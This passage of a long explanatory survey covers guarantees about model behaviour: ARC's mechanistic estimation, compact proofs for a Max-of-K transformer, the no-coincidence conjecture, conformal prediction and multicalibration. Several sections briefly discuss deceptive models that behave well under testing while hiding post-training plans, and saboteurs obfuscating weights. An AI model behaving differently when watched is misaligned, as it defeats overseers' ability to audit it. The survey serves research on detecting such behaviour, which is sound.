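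A good estimator would be useful for training a model as well as evaluating it. The estimates from cumulant propagation change smoothly with the weights, so a developer can adjust the weights to reduce the estimated failure rate. Ordinary training can respond only to failures that occur on the training data, and if one input in a billion leads to disaster, the data may not contain any such input. An estimate deduced from the weights could still include the contribution of these rare inputs.

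The inputs needn't come from a distribution that anyone can sample. For example, if a model misbehaves when given the prime factors of a large number, the centre wants to be able to train this behaviour away without factoring the number.

So far, the evidence for this kind of training is a small demonstration. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only mechanistic estimates of the difference between them. The training worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. The researchers suspect this is because their estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and training moves the weights away from random.

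### Why trained weights are harder

Training need not make the average output of a very small network hard to compute. If the inputs are normally distributed, the average of each first-layer ReLU unit depends only on the mean and variance of its pre-activation, so the average of a weighted sum of those units is easy to compute, whatever the weights. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of a trained ReLU network's output and checks them against sampling. Extending the formulas to several layers would require treating each layer as normally distributed, so they would no longer be exact.

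In the earlier example, the error appeared at the second ReLU. Such errors stay small in a wide random network because each unit sums many weakly related quantities. Training can undo this by making particular combinations of three or more units matter a lot. Cumulant propagation drops most of those combinations and has no rule for choosing which to keep. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random weights are part of the base case, and the missing inductive step is a way to update an explanation after each step of training.

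The centre has made partial progress on one case, an MLP with a very wide random hidden layer, a trained second layer and an activation function at the output. A polynomial approximates the sum fed into this final function. The explanation has room for the coefficients G needs, and the centre believes E could learn them during training. G must then add up an infinite series built from these coefficients. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but the centre had not finished a faster method when it described the work in 2025.

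A more general idea is to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. An estimator that works for random weights might then work for that distribution. The description would in effect be a compressed version of the weights, but compressing the weights directly doesn't always help. If a network first applies a one-way function to its weights and then computes with the result, the useful structure may be in the result, and a short description of the weights may not reveal it.

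AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows another difficulty. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, so in principle a very short program can specify them. But that program has to repeat all of the training, which makes it useless to an estimator with little time. The centre suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. It admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and says that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign.

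David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the centre, raises a related objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A deceptive model's plans for after training have no effect on its performance during training. To cover those plans, an explanation of limited length therefore has to include something that doesn't help to explain the model's performance, while leaving out countless other irrelevant details. Matolcsi didn't see how a search for explanations could distinguish the plans from those details. The centre replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer and bolder answers to most questions of this kind, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

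### What counts as mechanistic

The principle requires an algorithm to be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not formally defined. Ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions, the time limit and the error bound, so there would be nothing to prove without this one. Because the term has no formal definition, nobody can strictly prove or refute the principle in general, although people can still agree on whether a particular algorithm is mechanistic.

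The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole model or in its parts. If two units are correlated on 100 random inputs, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general. It also may not build a complicated object from the weights, test it on 100 samples and use the average. Otherwise, a deceptive model's good behaviour under test could indirectly affect the estimate. The next section covers the no-coincidence conjecture, the centre's attempt to state part of this idea precisely.

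### Real inputs and hidden structure

The results for random MLPs assume that the inputs are normal, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people will ask a language model. The centre proposes to learn about the inputs from samples and about the model from its weights. Suppose a pressure reading follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and the model fails whenever the reading is above 5. The failure rate is then about 3 in 10 million, so 10,000 readings will almost certainly include no failures. But the same readings determine the mean to within about 0.02, which is enough to calculate the failure rate to within about 11%.

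The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution. If extreme readings are more common than in a normal distribution, the estimate will be far too low, as in any extrapolation from ordinary cases to rare ones. The centre accepts ordinary statistics here because training may have selected the model's weights to look good to people, while nothing has selected nature's parameters to fool them. This defence is weaker when the inputs come from people trying to make the model fail. The centre says it has spent little time on the problem of real data, but now sees a series of well-defined technical questions in it.

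Obfuscation could defeat any efficient analysis of the finished weights, so the centre plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything can disguise it. "Train and explain" allows this because E receives the same random seed as T and can follow every step. But the plan helps only the developer or an auditor with a complete record of the training run, so an auditor can't use it to certify a model of unknown origin.

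Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in August 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they found that way, and he hopes that gradient descent can also find explanations for the patterns it finds, but he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the centre will know within 6 to 12 months.

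## Proofs and checkable explanations of average behaviour

A mechanistic estimate for a particular trained model comes with no proof that it is accurate. An auditor might prefer a short argument that anyone can check without trusting the person who found it. One option is a proof that the model's average performance is at least some stated value. Researchers have written such proofs for small networks, but the shorter proofs give weaker bounds. The other option is an explanation that makes the behaviour unsurprising without proving it. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that short explanations of this kind always exist for a certain class of very surprising facts.

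### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied Max-of-K, a task in which a network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. With K = 4, there are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) equally likely inputs. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, from different random starting points. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

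Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights. The argument shows that, for every network with this architecture, that number is at most the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record of the run makes up nearly all of the proof, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

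A program that always outputs 0 gives a valid but useless lower bound on the network's accuracy. The brute-force program runs the network on every input and outputs its exact accuracy. With K = 4 numbers per input, the largest K for which this was feasible, it takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. With ten numbers, it would take about 170 billion times as many.

### How understanding shortens the proof

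The researchers examined the networks' parameters and found that the networks work in two steps. The attention layer first gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number goes up by 1. If the input is 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 gets about 53% of the total weight. The network then raises each number's output score in proportion to its weight, so the largest number usually gets the highest score, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

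The first shortcut uses the way attention adds up. For a fixed last number and a given wrong answer, and ignoring the order of the other numbers, the right answer's lead over the wrong one times the total attention weight is a sum with one term for each number in the input. The sum for (41, 40, 12, 7) is therefore the average of the sums for (41, 40, 40, 7) and (41, 12, 12, 7). If both are positive, so is their average. A program can then check only inputs with at most three different numbers, which gives on the order of 64³ cases, or about 262,000. Because order has a small effect, the program assumes the worst order in each case.

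This "cubic" proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%. Going from four numbers to ten would make it only about six times longer.

Shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assume that the most harmful one is present. They also bound the effects of different parts of the network separately. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

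| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the simplification error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick avoids adding together worst cases that can't happen at the same time. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead, and both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the first part contributes 0 and the second about 10. When y is 2, the first contributes 10 and the second about 0. The second part also varies by up to 1 in either direction, depending on another number. The total is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the proof fails. The trick moves the second part's average for each y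 into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is never below −1, and the bound is 9. Using the trick requires knowing which variable matters most to each part, and omitting it halves the accuracy that the proof can establish.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found throughout that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. They also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The count is about a billion for brute force (one for each of the 64 output scores on each input), about 16,000 for the cubic proof, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of the network tended to give better bounds.

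The cubic proof gives a looser bound on average accuracy than testing does. Ten thousand random inputs would include about eight failures, from which a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. The proof only shows that the rate is at most 4.7%. However, the proof cannot approve a bad network by chance, as random testing can. It also gives a worst-case guarantee for about 16 million specific inputs, because it identifies them and shows that the network gets each one right. If the input distribution changes, adding up the new probabilities of those inputs gives a new bound on accuracy. The proof does not rule out failure on all of the remaining 790,000 inputs.

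### Why small errors add up

A short proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations and then bounds the errors this introduces. Suppose 64 units each have an error of 0.01 in an unknown direction, and the next unit adds them up. If the directions are unrelated, the total error is typically about 0.08. A proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for 0.64, eight times as much. If the bound grows by an extra factor of eight at each of four layers, it ends up about 4,000 times too large.

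Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one pattern in the product is about 600 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, and each simplification also causes little error. But if the errors are assumed to combine in the worst possible way, their total is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound is useless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the shortcut was meant to avoid that multiplication.

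The researchers call these errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short, human-readable description of why the errors don't build up. If so, understanding the network's main algorithm better wouldn't solve the problem, because the errors are what a description of that algorithm leaves out. A deeper network has more layers in which the bounds can grow. The researchers suggest, as one remedy, replacing worst-case assumptions about the errors with heuristic assumptions about typical ones.

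### Later work on compact proofs

Later researchers have mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a bound on the network's performance. A good explanation gives a tight bound from a short computation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of four or five objects. The paper converted its own and previously published explanations of such networks into proofs, and argued that the earlier explanations were incomplete. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are only 14,400 pairs to check, and brute force gives an exact answer with little computation. The short proofs are therefore useful here as a test of understanding,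 since the guarantee is easy to get without them.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites this work and a study of modular addition as evidence that non-trivial bounds are possible on more interesting tasks than Max-of-K. It proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder, which learns to describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. This could reduce how much people interpret by hand, but the proof must still bound whatever the features leave out.

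*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that explain a vision network by searching for a small part of it that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee is worst-case because it covers every input in the region. It doesn't imply that the network is accurate, since the part and the whole could both be wrong.

### Reasons that fall short of proof

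Mathematicians often believe statements they can't prove. For example, most think that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Timothy Gowers proposed the principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, which would justify this belief. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, and nobody sees any sign of one.

A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about primes.

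Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center turned the principle into a mathematical statement in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that each have a unique input for every output. Such a circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Let P(C) be the property that

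no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a string π and accepts or rejects, such that:

1. For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

The string π serves as the explanation. To make "random" precise, Neyman suggests n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three bits, the wiring between layers is random, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! reversible functions on three bits.

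### How unlikely the property is

Cryptographers conjecture that a deep enough random reversible circuit looks, to any efficient observer, like a completely random rearrangement of all the 3n-bit strings. For such a rearrangement, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros has a chance of about 2^-n of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n).

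When n is 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the property were a matter of chance, each of these inputs would violate it with probability about one in a million. We would then expect about a million violations, and the chance of none would be around 10^-455,000. Neyman's recipe produces fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of this size, so we would not expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

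Some circuits do have this property, such as the one that flips every bit. It turns the final zeros into ones, so an input ending in n zeros never gives an output ending in n zeros. The reason is obvious for this circuit, and the conjecture is that every other circuit with the property also has a reason for it.

The centre first considered a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. This didn't work because V could ignore π and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also turn out to be constant, so always outputting 1 is unsurprising. Using reversible circuits avoids this second problem. Testing a few inputs no longer works either, because violations are so rare that in a typical random circuit with n = 100, a tester would need about 10^30 inputs ending in zeros to find one.

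### The relation to NP and coNP

The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" has a short proof that can be checked efficiently. Deciding whether C has property P is in coNP because a single violating input proves that it doesn't. It is also among the hardest problems in coNP. To show this with the pump classifier, we can build a circuit on 300 bits, made up of a 100-bit pump input x, 100 spare bits and 100 final bits. The circuit changes nothing if x is a failing input, and otherwise flips all the final bits. It therefore has property P exactly when the classifier has no failing inputs. Deciding whether two circuits always give the same output is equally hard, even when both are reversible, as Jordan (2013) proved in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*.

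If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every true claim that a model has no failing inputs would then have a short proof. Most complexity theorists and the centre think NP and coNP differ. The conjecture is weaker because V may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits.

Neyman gives an example that shows why V needs this leeway. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and transforms the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2^n different inputs to the second part end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of violating the property. The expected number of violations is therefore one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. Many such circuits thus have the property by luck. V has to accept these, but it may be unable to distinguish them from the other 63%. It can accept every circuit of this kind, because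 circuits that leave a third of their input unchanged are an extremely small share of random circuits.

V must therefore recognise any structure that might produce the property. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the centre says that V could start by counting the gates of each type and accepting any circuit whose proportions look unusual. The centre chose 99% mainly for simplicity, and suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits.

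*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves a related result. Each circuit that V wrongly accepts has a short proof of this, consisting of π and a violating input. Standard theory therefore gives an efficient translation f such that f(C) lacks the property exactly when V wrongly accepts C. If C has the property, so does f(C), and V accepts both given the right explanations. A stricter verifier can therefore require explanations for both C and f(C) without rejecting any circuit that has the property.

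The proof assumes that each such round removes at least a fixed fraction of the wrongly accepted circuits. If that fraction is 10%, 88 rounds reduce the error from 1% to one in a million. But each round can raise the length of the explanations and the running time to a higher power, so both may grow enormously. This growth prevents anyone from repeating the rounds until the error is zero and concluding that NP = coNP.

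### Looking for a counterexample

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every efficient verifier fails. That is, for each verifier V that rejects 99% of random circuits, and for any polynomial limit on explanation length, some circuit with the property would have no explanation within the limit that V accepts. One commenter argued that nobody could exhibit an infinite family of such circuits, because the proof that they all have the property could itself be the explanation. Neyman replied that a refutation could still show that each verifier fails on some circuit without identifying that circuit.

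Assuming that hardly any random circuits have the property, refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. This is because if NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. Nobody has managed to prove either result, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence for the conjecture. The centre thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance.

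Critics in the discussion argued that many mathematical facts are true for no reason. For example, a simple program may run for thousands of steps without stopping, and there may be no shorter explanation than the run itself. Hilton answered that the principle covers only coincidences that are too unlikely to expect given the number of places one could look. About a thousand statements are 10 bits long. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be, and their truth needs no explanation. Property P is different because its chance of holding is far smaller than one over the number of circuits.

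This answer treats circuits as if they were picked at random, so a counterexample would have to be constructed deliberately. Obfuscation is an obvious candidate because it could hide why a circuit has the property. But the conjecture requires only that an explanation exists, even if someone who has only the obfuscated circuit might never find it. The explanation could contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, and V could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results.

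There is little positive evidence. The centre sampled small reversible circuits from among those that have the property, and Neyman reports that the reason was immediately obvious in each one. It isn't clear that this would hold for large circuits. The centre also proved a similar principle for graphs with far too many triangles, which are sets of three points all linked to each other. With three groups of 10,000 points and a 1% chance of a link between points in different groups, one expects about a million triangles, give or take a thousand or so. A graph with well over ten million is an outrageous coincidence, and there is always a short string that identifies the structure responsible. The centre considers this result fairly uninteresting, because triangles are too simple for the structure behind them to be well hidden.

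There has been little direct progress since. An informal set of notes, *refuting NCP*, describes an attempt to build a counterexample from random logical formulas, which are often unsatisfiable but have no short proof of unsatisfiability in standard proof systems. The notes later set these examples aside because they don't meet the conjecture's conditions. The amplification post suggests that the conjecture is more likely false than true, and many theoretical computer scientists reportedly agree.

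*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version of the conjecture in which random neural networks replace random circuits. Using an approximation from physics-style analysis of wide networks, it finds that the networks' outputs on different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4 on such inputs, so a constant would first have to be subtracted from it. The networks may also have to be exponentially wide for their outputs to be as independent as those of random circuits. The paper takes no position on whether its conjecture is true.

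The centre formulated the original conjecture in 2023 and, when publishing it, said it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. But the centre still relies on the underlying idea, and in 2025 it said that a refutation might lead it to change its research direction. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the centre says it once expected to accept some facts about a model's computation without explanation, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It now expects to explain every such fact, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from the outside world.

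### What one could claim about a trained model

Suppose an auditor has a compact proof that the pump classifier is right on at least 99% of uniformly random inputs. The auditor can then claim that level of accuracy regardless of how the model was trained or who supplied the proof. A saboteur could make the proof hard to find but couldn't make a correct proof support a false bound. The proof gives little information about failures rarer than one in a hundred. Lowering the guaranteed error rate to one in a billion would require a proof that accounts for nearly every small error in the network.

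An explanation that V accepts supports a much weaker claim. The 300-bit circuit that has property P exactly when the classifier has no failing inputs always leaves its first 200 bits unchanged, so it belongs to a tiny and highly structured group of circuits. V could accept every circuit in that group, whether or not it has property P, and still reject 99% of random circuits. The conjecture could therefore be true without giving the auditor any evidence about the pump. The 99% figure applies only to random circuits and does not bound the chance of wrongly approving a trained model. Showing that no explanation exists would prove that the circuit has a violating input, but nobody knows an efficient way to show this.

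The centre wants to use explanations to improve mechanistic estimates, which would give more information than acceptance alone. For the circuit that ignores a third of its input, the explanation would raise the estimated chance that the circuit has the property from almost zero to 37%. An auditor could then report a best estimate given the known structure, but not a bound on its error.

In a heuristic argument, we could treat the directions of the 64 small errors as unrelated and estimate a total of about 0.08, while a proof has to allow for 0.64. The heuristic estimate is probably much closer to the truth on typical inputs. But if training had produced a network in which all 64 errors line up on one rare input, the proof would still be right, while the heuristic estimate would be wrong for that input unless the explanation included the alignment.

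## Guarantees that hold for a group or after a passed test

A bound of ε on a model's average failure rate, whether it comes from tests, weights or a proof, implies only a bound of ε/p on the failure rate within a group of probability p. A tighter bound for the group requires evidence about the group itself, and an auditor who wants guarantees for many groups at once may run out of data or computing time. An alternative is to make the guarantee conditional on the data passing a test.

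### Prediction sets that are right on average

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set that contains the true answer with a stated probability. Suppose a model predicts how many hours a pump's seal will last. An engineer takes 999 pumps that played no part in training, measures the model's error on each, and finds that the 900th smallest error is 40 hours. For a new pump, the engineer reports the model's prediction plus or minus 40 hours. If the new pump comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the interval contains the seal's true lifetime.

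This argument works for every distribution and every model, though a bad model produces wide intervals. But the 90% is an average over all pumps, so the guarantee can hold even if the intervals are much less reliable for some of them. Suppose one pump in ten is old, and the interval is right for only 50% of old pumps. If it is right for 94.4% of the others, the overall coverage is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4%, or about 90%.

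If a group is known in advance, the engineer can fix this problem by calibrating the group separately. If 100 of the 999 pumps are old, the engineer uses the 91st smallest error among those 100 for every old pump. Each group needs at least nine pumps of its own for 90% coverage. With eight or fewer, the rule requires an error larger than any observed, so the interval is infinite.

### Why no method covers every input

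Ideally, the interval would have 90% coverage given each individual input. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that any method achieving this for every distribution produces intervals with infinite average length at almost every input whose own probability is zero.

The reason is that a sample contains almost no information about any one input. For any input x and any value y, we can change the distribution only in a neighbourhood of x so small that the sample almost certainly contains no points from it, and make y the right answer there. The method receives the same kind of sample, so it gives the same kind of interval at x, but that interval must now contain y 90% of the time. Since this holds for any y, the interval must contain each possible value with a probability of about 90%. A method can achieve this by reporting "any number at all" nine times in ten and an empty set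 otherwise, but those reports give the owner no information about the answer.

This limit is statistical. The proof depends only on the information in the sample, so unlimited computation would not help. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a different way. The theorem applies strictly to inputs that vary continuously, such as a pressure reading. But much the same difficulty arises if a pump's input is one of 2^100 equally likely strings, because no realistic sample will contain the string in question.

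Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage. When δ = 0.1, the ε/p bound implies that 99% coverage overall gives at least 90% in every such group. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 99% intervals are 57% wider than the 90% ones. For groups of one in a thousand, the engineer needs 99.99% coverage overall, which makes the intervals more than twice as wide as the 90% ones and requires at least 9,999 held-out pumps. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

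Limiting the guarantee to a list of groups can make the intervals narrower. The method computes a separate error cutoff for each large enough group on the list, and gives each input the widest interval of any group it belongs to. How narrow the intervals are depends on the list's VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from the backdoor game. If the dimension is far below δ times the number of held-out examples, the intervals are nearly as narrow as this approach could make them with full knowledge of the distribution. If the groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 inputs in all possible ways, where n is the sample size, the intervals are no better than those from the easy solution. Groups of similar pumps, as measured by distance across 100 readings, have dimension 101, so a large sample is enough. But finding the widest interval over all such groups may take too much computation.

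For a manageable list of groups, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an efficient method whose coverage error is as small as the amount of data allows. The groups may overlap, and membership may depend on the true answer as well as the input. To look for unlisted groups, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a second model to predict whether the set contains the true answer. If the second model consistently beats a constant prediction of 90%, coverage must vary with the input. If it doesn't, coverage may be even, or the second model may be too weak to find the pattern.

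### Calibration on every group a test can pick out

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a guarantee for every group that a stated class C of efficient tests can pick out. Suppose a model gives each pump i a probability x_i of being unsafe, and the true probability is p_i. The model is α-calibrated on a group S if, for every value v,

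|v − average of p_i over the pumps in S with x_i = v| ≤ α,

after leaving out at most a fraction α of S. It is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in C that contains at least a fraction γ of all pumps.

Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 pumps a 10% chance of being unsafe, and 1,000 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole population. But if 1,000 of the pumps are old and 500 of those are unsafe, the prediction for old pumps is 40 percentage points too low. If C contains a test for age, multicalibration rules out this error.

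The tests must use only what is known when the model makes its prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are excellent overall, but they are much too high for A on its dry days. No forecaster could have avoided this, because nothing distinguished the dry days in advance.

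### The correction algorithm

The algorithm for multicalibration repeatedly finds a group on which the predictions are wrong and corrects them:

1. Give every pump a probability of 1/2.
2. Sort the predictions into bins of width λ.
3. For each group in C and each bin, compare the average prediction with the fraction of pumps that turned out to be unsafe. Skip any bin that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group.
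4. If the two differ by more than about α, shift the predictions for that part of the group by the difference and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no part of any group needs a shift.

In the example, the algorithm would raise the prediction for the old pumps from 10% to 50%. The process always ends, even though correcting one group can spoil the calibration of another that overlaps it. The proof uses the sum of (p_i − x_i)² over all pumps. Correcting the old pumps lowers this sum by 1,000 × 0.4², or 160. In general, each correction lowers it by at least α³λγN/16, where N is the number of pumps. The sum starts at no more than N and can't fall below zero, so there are at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections, regardless of how many groups C contains. This bound is 1.6 million when all three parameters are 0.1.

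The algorithm chooses which parts of the data to examine in the light of earlier answers, so it could end up fitting accidents of the sample. To limit this, it submits its current estimate and learns a new value only if that estimate is clearly wrong. Random noise added to the answers keeps any one example from having much influence. With λ = α, the number of labelled examples required is then of order

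log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5).

With α and γ at 0.1, this is 10 million times log|C|, ignoring constants. Later work found better rates for a standard measure that averages the calibration error. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) reports that the number of examples needed for ordinary multicalibration grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly a million examples, compared with about 10,000 to estimate a single average. The general lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) applies even when the number of groups grows only as log⁴(1/ε), so having few groups doesn't remove the need for this many examples.

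These bounds require far more samples for rare groups. Lowering γ from 0.1 to one in a million, roughly the share of cracked pumps under the uniform distribution, multiplies the original sample bound by about 30 million. The error α is additive, so a model calibrated to within one percentage point could still predict a negligible risk for a group that fails one time in 200.

Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that one can correct any existing model while raising its average squared error by less than 6α. Corrections that change the predictions a lot improve accuracy.

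### Why multicalibration needs a learner

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the running time of the basic algorithm grows with the number itself. If each group consists of the pumps with particular values for four of their 100 bits, there are about 63 million groups, which a computer can check one by one. If C contains every test that a circuit of 1,000 gates can perform, there are far too many for a computer to check this way.

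A faster algorithm has to find a miscalibrated group without trying them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues label each pump in a given bin with the model's error on it, and all other pumps with zero. A test that picks out a miscalibrated group then correlates with these labels. If some test in C has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner for C returns a function with a correlation of at least τ, where τ is smaller than ρ. The function may be outside C, but shifting the predictions in the direction it indicates still reduces the squared error, so an efficient learner gives an efficient correction algorithm.

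Conversely, an efficient algorithm for multicalibration yields an efficient weak agnostic learner for the same class, because if any large group in C correlates with the labels, the sign of a multicalibrated prediction must too. Multicalibration therefore requires solving the learning problem, which is believed to be hard for rich classes.

The functions with a secret key that defeated the efficient imitator show why. Suppose such a function outputs 1 for exactly the unsafe pumps, which are about half of all pumps. An efficient algorithm without the key can do no better than predict 1/2 for every pump, but a small circuit with the key built in can pick out a group that is always unsafe. A learner with unlimited time could find the key from the data, so the only obstacle is computation. In contrast, more computation can't help conformal prediction cover every input.

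A multicalibrated predictor of modest size also exists. If circuits of s gates can test membership in each group in C, one such predictor has a circuit of order s/(α⁴γ) gates. Pump data are unlikely to contain a hidden cryptographic key, and heuristic learners may find most of the groups that matter. But a heuristic learner's failure to find a miscalibrated group doesn't prove that none exists.

In conformal prediction, *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes "multivalid" coverage, which must hold within each group and also conditional on the cutoff used to build the prediction set.

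### Learning that tests its own assumption

Many efficient learning algorithms have guarantees that hold only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, and users often can't tell whether they do. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing each such learner with a tester. The pair must meet two conditions:

- For every distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner's rule misses its error bound.
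- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

The pair may reject data on which the learner would have done well. The first condition limits the chance that the data pass and the learner also returns a bad rule. If that chance is at most δ, the chance of a bad rule given a pass is at most δ divided by the chance of a pass, which is close to δ when the assumption is true. But if the data come from a distribution that passes only once in a thousand attempts, every pass could come with a bad rule, so the guarantee does not protect a user who keeps drawing new samples until one passes.

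The main example is the halfspace, a rule that multiplies each of n readings by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The labels may contain any amount of noise, and the learner's error must be at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error any halfspace achieves. If the readings are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a known algorithm runs in about n^(1/ε²) time, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. Without an assumption about the inputs, every known algorithm takes exponential time.

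No finite sample can establish that inputs are normal. Someone could draw a trillion points from the normal distribution, store them in a list and then produce inputs by picking from the list at random. The inputs would look normal until points began to repeat, after about a million draws, and a longer list would delay the repeats. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains that testable learning avoids this problem because the tester only has to detect inputs that would make the learner fail, not every departure from normality.

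Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks moments, which are averages of products of readings. A standard normal reading has an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3. A reading that is +1 or −1 with equal probability matches the first two values, but its average fourth power is 1, so the tester rejects it. With 100 readings and products of up to four of them, the tester compares about 4.6 million averages. The full test uses longer products, and discards extreme inputs first so that it can estimate the averages reliably.

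The learner fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its value to predict yes or no. A polynomial can approximate a halfspace except very near the jump in its output and very far from it. If the inputs' moments match those of the normal distribution, few inputs can lie in either region, whichever direction the halfspace faces. This fails for readings of ±1, because half of the inputs could lie exactly at the jump.

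### What the test costs

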